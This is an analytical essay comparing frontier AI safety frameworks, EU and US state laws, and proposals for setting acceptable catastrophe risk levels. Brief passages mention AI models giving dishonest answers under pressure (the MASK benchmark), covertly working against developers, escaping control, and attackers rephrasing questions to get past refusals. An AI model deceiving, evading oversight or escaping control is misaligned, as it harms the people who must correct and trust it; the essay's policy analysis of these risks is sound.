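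The 2025 rule is a better way to analyse risk but a looser promise. Under the 2023 rule, an outsider who knew a model's grades could tell whether it qualified for release. The 2025 rule requires a target for every safeguard, but OpenAI chooses the targets for each deployment and did not put them in the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, credits OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and mitigations fit together, but says the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its passages on safeguards specify no level of assurance.

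Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". That comparison overstates the change, because the old limit applied to risk after mitigation, while the new High threshold describes a model's ability without safeguards. OpenAI could release a highly capable model under either version of its policy, but it used to specify the grade to which mitigations had to reduce the risk and now leaves the required reduction to judgement.

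OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, has firmer wording. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless added mitigations reduce the risk enough. OpenAI also applies safety margins and records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning. The framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. But its rules on accepting and mitigating risk give no figure for an acceptable level. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

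In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the start of December 2026.

OpenAI has published parts of its newer thinking separately. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, it was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

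### Fixed measures and required results

Anthropic's policy up to version 2.2 closely combined the two kinds of commitment. Its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, were sets of protections modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to move it to a higher level. Each level had a deployment standard to protect against misuse and a security standard to protect against theft of the model's weights.

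Anthropic could comply with ASL-2, the level for less dangerous models, mainly by taking fixed measures: publishing a usage policy and a description of the model, training the model to refuse harmful requests, running automated checks for misuse, and following common security practices. The ASL-3 deployment standard also listed activities, such as mapping out the ways someone could misuse the model and building several layers of defence. But it required a specific result from red-teaming, which had to demonstrate that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to be able to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also had to show that it would find and fix breaches fast enough to prevent a meaningful increase in that ability.

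The imaginary developer described earlier, which released its model after a red team it commissioned got through in one attempt out of five, would probably have failed this standard. It could not easily have called consistent success "highly unlikely" after that result. It is unclear how much better the result would have had to be, since neither "highly unlikely" nor "consistently" has a numerical definition.

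The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal the weights, including criminal groups and terrorists but not the most capable state programmes. In version 2.2, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, roughly meaning employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. This narrowed the promise without removing any measure from a list, which shows that a company can weaken an outcome-based commitment by changing which failures count.

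Anthropic's policy also covered the possibility that a model would need ASL-3 protections before they were ready. Anthropic then had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels". The policy made this vague phrase more specific by requiring temporary measures to give the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic might, for example, block all answers on a dangerous subject while it finished building a more precise filter, or keep the weights on an isolated network. This duty was outcome-based, although the level of protection Anthropic had to match was partly a matter of judgement.

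OpenAI divides its 2025 requirements differently. For misuse, it requires a result and gives examples of safeguards only as illustrations. For the security of High-capability models, it requires specific practices, including encryption, tight limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. This division makes some sense because computer security has decades of accepted practice to draw on, as British safety inspectors do, whereas nobody has a proven method for stopping people from getting around a model's refusals. The list of security practices can still leave a gap if a thief is better equipped than OpenAI expected.

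Google DeepMind (2025) described a review procedure for models that reach a Critical Capability Level for misuse. Staff develop and refine safeguards, then write a safety case showing that these have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the case before general release. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in September 2025 DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels. The current version of the procedure has separate steps for assessing the risk before mitigation, assessing what remains afterwards, and deciding whether to accept it.

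This approach closely follows the outcome-based loop, and an argument can include protections that a test score would not reflect. The approach also depends heavily on what counts as "acceptable" and, as the Nimrod's safety case showed, on writers and reviewers not assuming the conclusion from the start.

### A limit on a test score

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote numbers into its August 2025 framework. Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark. MASK's testers first ask a model a question in a neutral way and record its answer. They then put it in a situation that rewards a false answer, and count how often it contradicts what it said before.

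These limits are easier to check than a judgement that safeguards are adequate, because anyone with the same questions and model can repeat the test and see whether xAI kept its promise. But the limits apply to test results, and the same result can accompany very different levels of risk.

The invented example from earlier has five serious attempts a year and a 1% chance of mass casualties from each if the model helps. Suppose that one answer is all the help an attacker needs, and that the model answers exactly 1 in 20 dangerous questions. If each attacker asks once and gives up, the yearly risk is 5 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0025, or 0.25%, half of that example's threshold. If each attacker instead asks in 50 different ways, with a separate 1 in 20 chance of an answer each time, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The yearly risk is then about 4.6%, nearly as high as the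 5% risk with no mitigations.

The error can also go the other way. If an attacker needed ten different answers and had only one chance at each, the same model would almost never provide all ten. Real attempts are also not independent, because someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it. To turn its limit into a risk threshold, xAI would need estimates of how many people will try, how persistent they will be, how much each answer helps them, and what other obstacles they face.

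The limit on dishonesty is less directly tied to the harm. A model could give false answers in 49% of the pressured cases and still pass. No established method converts a model's MASK score into a probability of losing control of the model, so it is hard to tell why the limit should be 50% rather than 10%.

### What stops work

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the most specific instructions for what to do if safeguards fell short. If interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It would also not train another model of equal or greater ability until it met the ASL-3 security standard. Under version 1.1 of Meta's framework, the company would halt development only at Critical risk, and would keep High-risk models internal until mitigations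 reduced the risk to Moderate.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it had "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read alone, that clause is procedural, because OpenAI could end the halt by writing an adequate standard. But the framework also requires a result, which is that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks during development, regardless of any plans for release.

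OpenAI had no Critical models at the time and expected to update its Preparedness Framework before it had one. In September 2026, with the update apparently still unfinished, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement described the safeguards OpenAI required for such a model, but the framework itself still had no Critical standard.

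The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies make looser commitments than this. They use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major actions, including pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Companies also tend to commit to developing mitigations later instead of specifying them in advance, so outsiders cannot judge whether the planned response would be adequate.

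### Who decides

In all of these frameworks, the developer judges its own compliance. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can act without waiting for the group's advice. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework gave the decision to the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, with the board and an outside trust informed. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of DeepMind's framework, welcomes the stronger security standard and new capability levels but finds the governance section thin and external accountability limited.

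Internal judges can see unreleased models and confidential test results, and can decide within days. But they work for a company that earns money from releases, and a vague standard leaves more to their judgment. An executive has much more room to be generous when confirming that safeguards are sufficient than when confirming that a score is below 5%.

The study found few internal checks on this. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

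In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside organisations that would get closer access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The four can get access to source code, training data and unfinished models. Their work should produce better evidence about residual risk, but their announced role is to assess and report. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to go ahead.

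### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed comparison of these texts. Its six authors, from the research organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. For each score, they gave a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

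Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The authors also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, which came to 54%. The results by area were:

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of each |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
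| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by adopting one another's practices. This would help much less with risk analysis, which includes setting a risk tolerance and linking it to measurable thresholds. All twelve companies, including xAI, scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions.

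The percentages rate companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and they reflect whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good. A score of 34% therefore does not mean that Anthropic is 34% safe, or twice as safe as a company with 17%. The study acknowledges that the scoring involves subjective judgement. Its criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues. Campos and Papadatos also co-wrote the study, so the scores partly measure how far companies agree with that approach. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all revised their frameworks since the study.

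### Do the frameworks estimate the remaining risk?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, criticises the frameworks for not estimating residual risk, the risk that remains after protections are in place. Without that estimate, neither a company nor the readers of its policy can know whether the protections it promised are enough.

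The criticism is less accurate for the latest texts. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires every Safeguards Report to assess residual risk, and in 2026 OpenAI wrote that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Google DeepMind's current framework also includes a step for residual risk. But these frameworks mostly express risk through tiers of capability, and none of them states a maximum probability of catastrophe. A company can therefore conclude that its remaining risk is acceptable without publishing a numerical estimate of that risk or a numerical limit to compare it with.

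Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, accepts that early commitments lack a full justification, but thinks companies should make them anyway and improve them by revision. If companies wait until someone can justify a threshold rigorously, they could have no commitments while models become dangerous. A rough commitment also forces a company to build tests, assign responsibility and discover which of its rules don't work.

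OpenAI's record gives him some support. The company tried measuring risk by retesting the mitigated model, recognised that this was a poor method, and replaced it with a better one. In 2026 it also broadened its definition of a covered disaster, at least in the framework it wrote for regulators.

Revision can also loosen a promise, and the 2025 study found several cases in which companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. OpenAI did publish a change log with its 2025 framework, where it explained that it had removed the Low and Medium grades because they played no practical part in its work. It did not mention that Medium had been the highest grade at which it could release a model. OpenAI had also promised in 2023 that qualified independent parties would audit its evaluations, but in 2025 it promised outside evaluation only where it thought a deployment warranted deeper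 testing, and "when available and feasible". Karnofsky's argument is strongest if readers can see each change and the reason for it. A numerical risk threshold would help, because anyone could notice if a company raised it.

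## What do laws and proposed shared standards require?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have given legal force to parts of the safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. None has set a maximum probability of catastrophe. The European rules come closest to an outcome-based commitment, because a company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. However, the company decides what "acceptable" means. The American state laws mainly hold a company to its own published statements.

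### The European Union: a required result at a level the company chooses

The EU's AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful general-purpose models, but gives little detail on how. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies that detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter applies to models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, which in July 2025 meant every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

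The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't have to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must identify the systemic risks, estimate the probability and severity of each, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and repeats the process. This is almost the same process as in an outcome-based commitment, but the Code does not require numerical estimates. A company may rate a risk as "moderate" or describe it as unlikely but high-impact.

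To decide what is acceptable, the company divides each risk into tiers. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one the model has not reached. It may add risk estimates to the definitions but need not. It must also outline the protections each tier would require and justify its claim that these tiers keep the risk acceptable. The company must finish this framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and must log and explain any later change.

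The company then applies a safety margin, which must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its capabilities, and that people find ways around the protections. The imaginary developer from earlier estimated a yearly risk of 0.25% against its threshold of 0.5%. Suppose it allows for attackers getting past its protections twice as often as its red team did, and for better tools raising their chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. The estimated risk becomes 5 × 0.1 × 0.015 = 0.0075, or 0.75%, and the model fails. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a company that allowed for smaller errors could pass the same model.

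If the company finds a risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, it must reduce the risk before proceeding. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, and repeat the assessment. The rule covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it.

The Code also contains lists of steps, especially for security, but a company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The imaginary developer that dropped its promised filter and gave the model only to vetted laboratories could make a similar argument about misuse. Samwald and colleagues encourage regulators to recognise other methods if a company can show that they are at least as safe.

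Each company therefore sets its own level, but it must defend that level to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office receives the unredacted framework and a report on each model. The report must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable, what margins the company used, and what foreseeable changes would undermine the explanation. It must also compare the risk that remains after mitigations with the risk from the model's full abilities, which makes it easier to see how much the company relies on those mitigations.

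The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. If the tests raise serious concerns, it can require more mitigations, and it can have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

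The Commission can reject a company's reasoning even if the company signed the Code, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical level of acceptable risk. The Commission would therefore have to argue that the company's tiers were inappropriate, its margin too small or its evidence too weak, which is harder than showing that the company missed a published limit.

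### California: a company's own words

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It does not set a limit on how probable such an incident may be.

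The framework has to cover certain subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds, chooses mitigations and reviews whether they are adequate. The developer decides what to promise on each subject. This can produce odd results, as the imaginary developer's three choices show:

| What the developer published | What it did | Estimated yearly risk | Followed its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | Took all four and released the model | 1% | Yes |
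| A threshold of 0.5% | Took the same four steps and released the model | 1% | No |
| Four steps | Skipped the filter and served only vetted laboratories | 0.05% | No |

A developer that published only the steps could lawfully release a model at twice the risk it thought anyone should accept, while another could break the law with a release 20 times safer unless it amended its framework first. The law also gives companies a reason to make vague commitments, because the state could prove a breach of a numerical limit like xAI's more easily than a breach of a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

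SB 53 still improves on a voluntary promise. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot drop a commitment without disclosing it. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest company covered.

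### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have set a legal limit on the risk itself by banning a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The limit wasn't a number, but a court would have decided what "unreasonable" meant, and a company could not have defended itself merely by showing that it had followed its own plan.

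The amended law does not appear to include the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53, and it now relies on published frameworks and incident reports. New York kept some stricter terms. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million, and a new state office will oversee the companies. The law is due to take effect in January 2027. Business Standard describes both states' laws as measures on transparency, testing and accountability that do not limit how fast models can improve.

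Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, so that companies are not the only ones checking their own compliance. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework, the audit makes it harder for the company to skip a promised step but does not fix a framework that requires too little. To also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, an auditor would need a defined limit on acceptable risk, and no state has set one.

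Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company supports two California bills on who may do such checks. Both had passed the state's legislature by September. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. Lehane also conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks.

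### How a company turns the duties into documents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 serves as its published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the fuller framework it needs under the EU Code. The Code requires risk tiers, so OpenAI describes three each for cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model offers about as much help as public sources, or some technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes obstacles that keep small groups from attacking on a large scale. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

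These tiers describe abilities, as the Code permits, and OpenAI again judges from all the evidence whether a model has reached one. The document has no completed tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory. The Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation too, so the fuller version sent to the AI Office would need to include some.

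Much of the rest of OpenAI's framework assigns responsibility and sets dates. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States, and the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees risk for Europe. OpenAI will reassess the framework at least once a year and decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. An outsider can check these steps far more easily than the promise to keep residual risk within "acceptable levels".

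OpenAI has one document for legal compliance and another, its Preparedness Framework, for its own approach, which it says can go beyond the law. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has two, a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and its Responsible Scaling Policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that Anthropic will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and a different one "for real".

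A company may have an innocent reason for keeping stricter rules out of its legal framework. It may want to try them out without risking a fine each time it revises them, and it might promise less if everything had to go in the legal document. But SB 53's duty to comply applies to the framework a company publishes under the law, and the stricter promise may be in the other document. For example, OpenAI's rule that halts development at Critical capability is in its Preparedness Framework, and its Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent. Readers can learn what a company must do from its legal framework, but they need to read both documents to learn what it intends to do.

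### Amodei's five principles

In October 2026 Anthropic was lobbying for a federal bill that would let the government block a release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an independent evaluator who found a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion of damage, would have 72 hours to report it to the Department of Commerce. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge, and the judge, not the company, would make the final decision on whether to stop the release. Like SB 53, the reported terms specify how large the harm must be but not how likely.

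On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a wider law built on five principles. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, gives the fullest account of their terms:

| Principle | What the developer would have to do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risk before release, and also when it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally | Steps |
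| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by the government or an approved third party; regulators could block a model that poses an unacceptable risk to society | Steps, plus a result that regulators judge |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators access close to that of employees | Steps |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | A fixed step, which regulators could extend |
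| Capability-matched standards | Meet safety and security standards that match what the model can do, or face a ban on training or deployment | A result |

The capability-matched standards are the closest to an outcome-based commitment. A company whose protections fell short could not satisfy them by spending time or filing a report. They resemble Karnofsky's if-then commitments, except that a regulator would judge whether the company had met the condition. But Amodei has published only an outline, and lawmakers could still turn the standards into a list of steps or require a result without setting a level for it.

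The waiting period works in the opposite way. It addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with less and less human involvement, by giving researchers time to study a new model before it influences the next one. An outsider with access to a company's records can check compliance by counting days, without agreeing on any theory of risk. This is useful because, as Business Standard points out, there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor.

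But the end of a 60-day wait is not evidence of safety. Researchers might find a serious problem on day 59, or find nothing because they don't yet know what to look for. Amodei's proposal to let regulators extend the wait would partly address this, if they had a standard for ending it. The wait would also slow a company by less than its full length, because its engineers could keep using the previous model.

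Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants in law. The wait starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Until it ends, the company will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe to use internally. That exception is sensible, but the line between the two kinds of research is blurry, because a model that finds errors in a training environment could make its successor both safer and more capable. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model to improve security and alignment.

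Amodei would leave existing liability law in place, so a company that followed every rule could still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. This would give companies a reason to look for dangers that the required steps miss. Liability has limits for catastrophes, because a court can award damages only afterwards and the company might be unable to pay them. Amodei thinks liability is insufficient without regulation.

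thezvi supports required risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a determined company would find hard to game. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports a more basic objection, that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban like that would need a capability threshold but no judgement about safeguards, because none would be enough.

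### OpenAI's rising limits

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They argue that people could lose control of an AI that became too intelligent for them to understand, even if it shared their values.

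To measure how far a model has advanced, they suggest combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, while a probability of one in ten gives a perplexity of 10.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes several problems with this measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Even without these problems, the measure would track capability rather than risk.

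The requirement to demonstrate adequate safeguards concerns a result, but Altman and Brockman do not define a test for it. They suggest that the first threshold should focus on whether people can still supervise what models do, but they do not specify where that threshold should be, what would count as adequate supervision, who would check, or what would happen to a company that went ahead without meeting the requirement. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. His main disagreement with Altman and Brockman is about who decides, since they rely on agreement between laboratories and he wants a law.

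### The planned standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an organisation that could write shared rules, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies do not appear to have launched it by the start of December.

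Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint AI safety body that would turn their safety promises into specific, testable criteria, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*. This could fix a central weakness of the current frameworks if the criteria defined phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" in measurable terms. The companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about running the body, but had not decided whether it would test models itself or only write standards.

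In a White House accord signed on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the agreement is not legally binding and has no detailed technical standards for what the auditors must test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

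*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is private, but federal law requires most brokers to join it, a government agency oversees it and approves its rules, and it can expel a firm from the business. Under the plan reported in September, the AI body would have no government oversight. Unless a law required membership, a developer that disliked a standard could leave, and one that never joined would have no duty to meet it.

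## How is an acceptable level of risk chosen?

Neither the leading AI companies' frameworks nor the European and American laws described so far set a maximum probability of catastrophe. A regulator or standards body that wanted to set one could not get the number from testing alone. Tests can help estimate how large a risk is, but how much risk is acceptable depends on what people value and what they would give up to be safer.

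### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability of a given amount of harm, while a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add protections. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches a risk threshold for cybercrime, under which an AI system may add at most a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that criminals cause a set amount of economic damage. A capability threshold for the same danger might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network.

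Developers can test capabilities more easily than they can estimate risk, which also depends on how many people try to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster, without asking how likely that was. A company that ignores likelihood can set its capability thresholds too strict or too loose.

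They recommend that a company choose its risk threshold first and use it to help set its capability thresholds. The imaginary developer from earlier had a risk threshold of 0.5% a year and expected five serious attempts to make a biological weapon. To stay within that threshold without safeguards, each attempt could have at most a 0.005 ÷ 5 = 0.001 chance of success. The developer would set its capability threshold at the point where a model gives a determined novice more than a 1 in 1,000 chance, and it would need to work out which test results indicate that much help. If it expected 50 attempts, the capability threshold would fall to a 1 in 10,000 chance.

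A risk threshold lets a company compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that it doesn't spend heavily on one risk while neglecting a larger one. Committing to it in advance also keeps the company from choosing a threshold afterwards to fit its risk estimate. Because a threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers can adopt better ones as they invent them.

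The main disadvantage of a risk threshold is that risk estimates are unreliable. There have been few AI incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. A strict limit also gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

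For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and to let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company whose risk estimate exceeds the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it is weaker than an outcome-based commitment. They expect companies to consider other factors too, including whether a competitor is about to release a similar model, so a company could exceed its risk threshold and still go ahead.

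### What a complete threshold states

A limit of "1% risk of catastrophe" is too vague to apply. A complete threshold specifies the harm, its maximum probability, the period covered, the people at risk, and whether the limit applies to one model, one company or the whole industry.

Campos and colleagues used the example of a 10% yearly limit on the risk that "a language model" enables damage to critical infrastructure. This limit includes a harm, a probability and a period, but "a language model" could mean one model or any model. If five developers each released a model with a 10% risk, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one model enabled such damage in a given year would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

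How strict a threshold should be also depends on how many scenarios it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is roughly the sum of the old limits. If an AI company narrowed its threshold from all biological attacks to attacks with one pathogen but kept the same number, it would have weakened its commitment.

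Koessler and colleagues suggest that measuring risk over a year would fit the business cycle, but they point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. A threshold that counted only attacks within a year of a model's release would miss attacks that took longer to prepare. They also think the threshold may need to cover harm anywhere in the world, since companies offer their models globally.

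Choosing an acceptable level of risk also requires deciding how to weigh the severity of harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm over a stated period, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. On that measure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths equals 100 certain deaths. Many people would consider the first worse, because a society can recover from 100 deaths more easily than from a million. Regulators in other industries often deal with this by setting separate limits for accidents of different sizes.

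### A worked risk budget

For illustration, suppose society tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that AI causes a given catastrophe, such as an attack that kills more than a million people. If five developers share the risk equally, each may contribute 1 in 50,000. A developer with four models on the market could then allow 1 in 200,000 per model. If each model could cause the catastrophe in two ways, by helping a terrorist or by escaping control, the developer might allow 1 in 400,000 for each way.

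| Level | Share of the budget | Maximum yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | All of it | 1 in 10,000 |
| One developer | One fifth | 1 in 50,000 |
| One model | One quarter of the developer's share | 1 in 200,000 |
| One route to harm | Half of the model's share | 1 in 400,000 |

Even the industry's limit adds up to about a 1% chance of catastrophe over a century. Yet the imaginary developer's threshold of 0.5% a year, if it applied to the same harm, would be 250 times the developer's share of that limit.

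A company also can't sensibly choose its own limit without knowing what the others are doing. If a sixth developer enters the market, either the total risk rises or everyone's share of the budget falls to 1 in 60,000, in which case a model that passed last year may now fail. Equal shares might also be unfair, since one developer may serve a few laboratories and another a billion people. A regulator could auction the shares or keep some in reserve for new companies, but someone would have to administer either scheme.

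Attributing the risk is difficult too. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" someone's action. If a terrorist could have used any of five equally capable models, the attack would have happened without the one he chose, so under a strict version of this test, none of the five developers caused it. An attacker might also combine several models, each of which seems safe alone. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that testing models one at a time can understate the risk from models that interact.

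*CENTRY* divides risk further by limiting how much each component of an AI system may contribute. It treats risk as changing with a model's data, computing power and conditions of use, so a developer might have to recheck its risk budget even if it had not retrained the model.

### Four ways to choose the number

The easiest method is to borrow a limit from another industry. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have done this, and many settled on a limit of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, one survey found accepted frequencies ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, so the choice of industry can change the limit by a factor of 100,000. Some regulators have instead looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving. But drivers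 choose to drive and benefit from it, while an engineered pandemic would also kill people who had never used AI.

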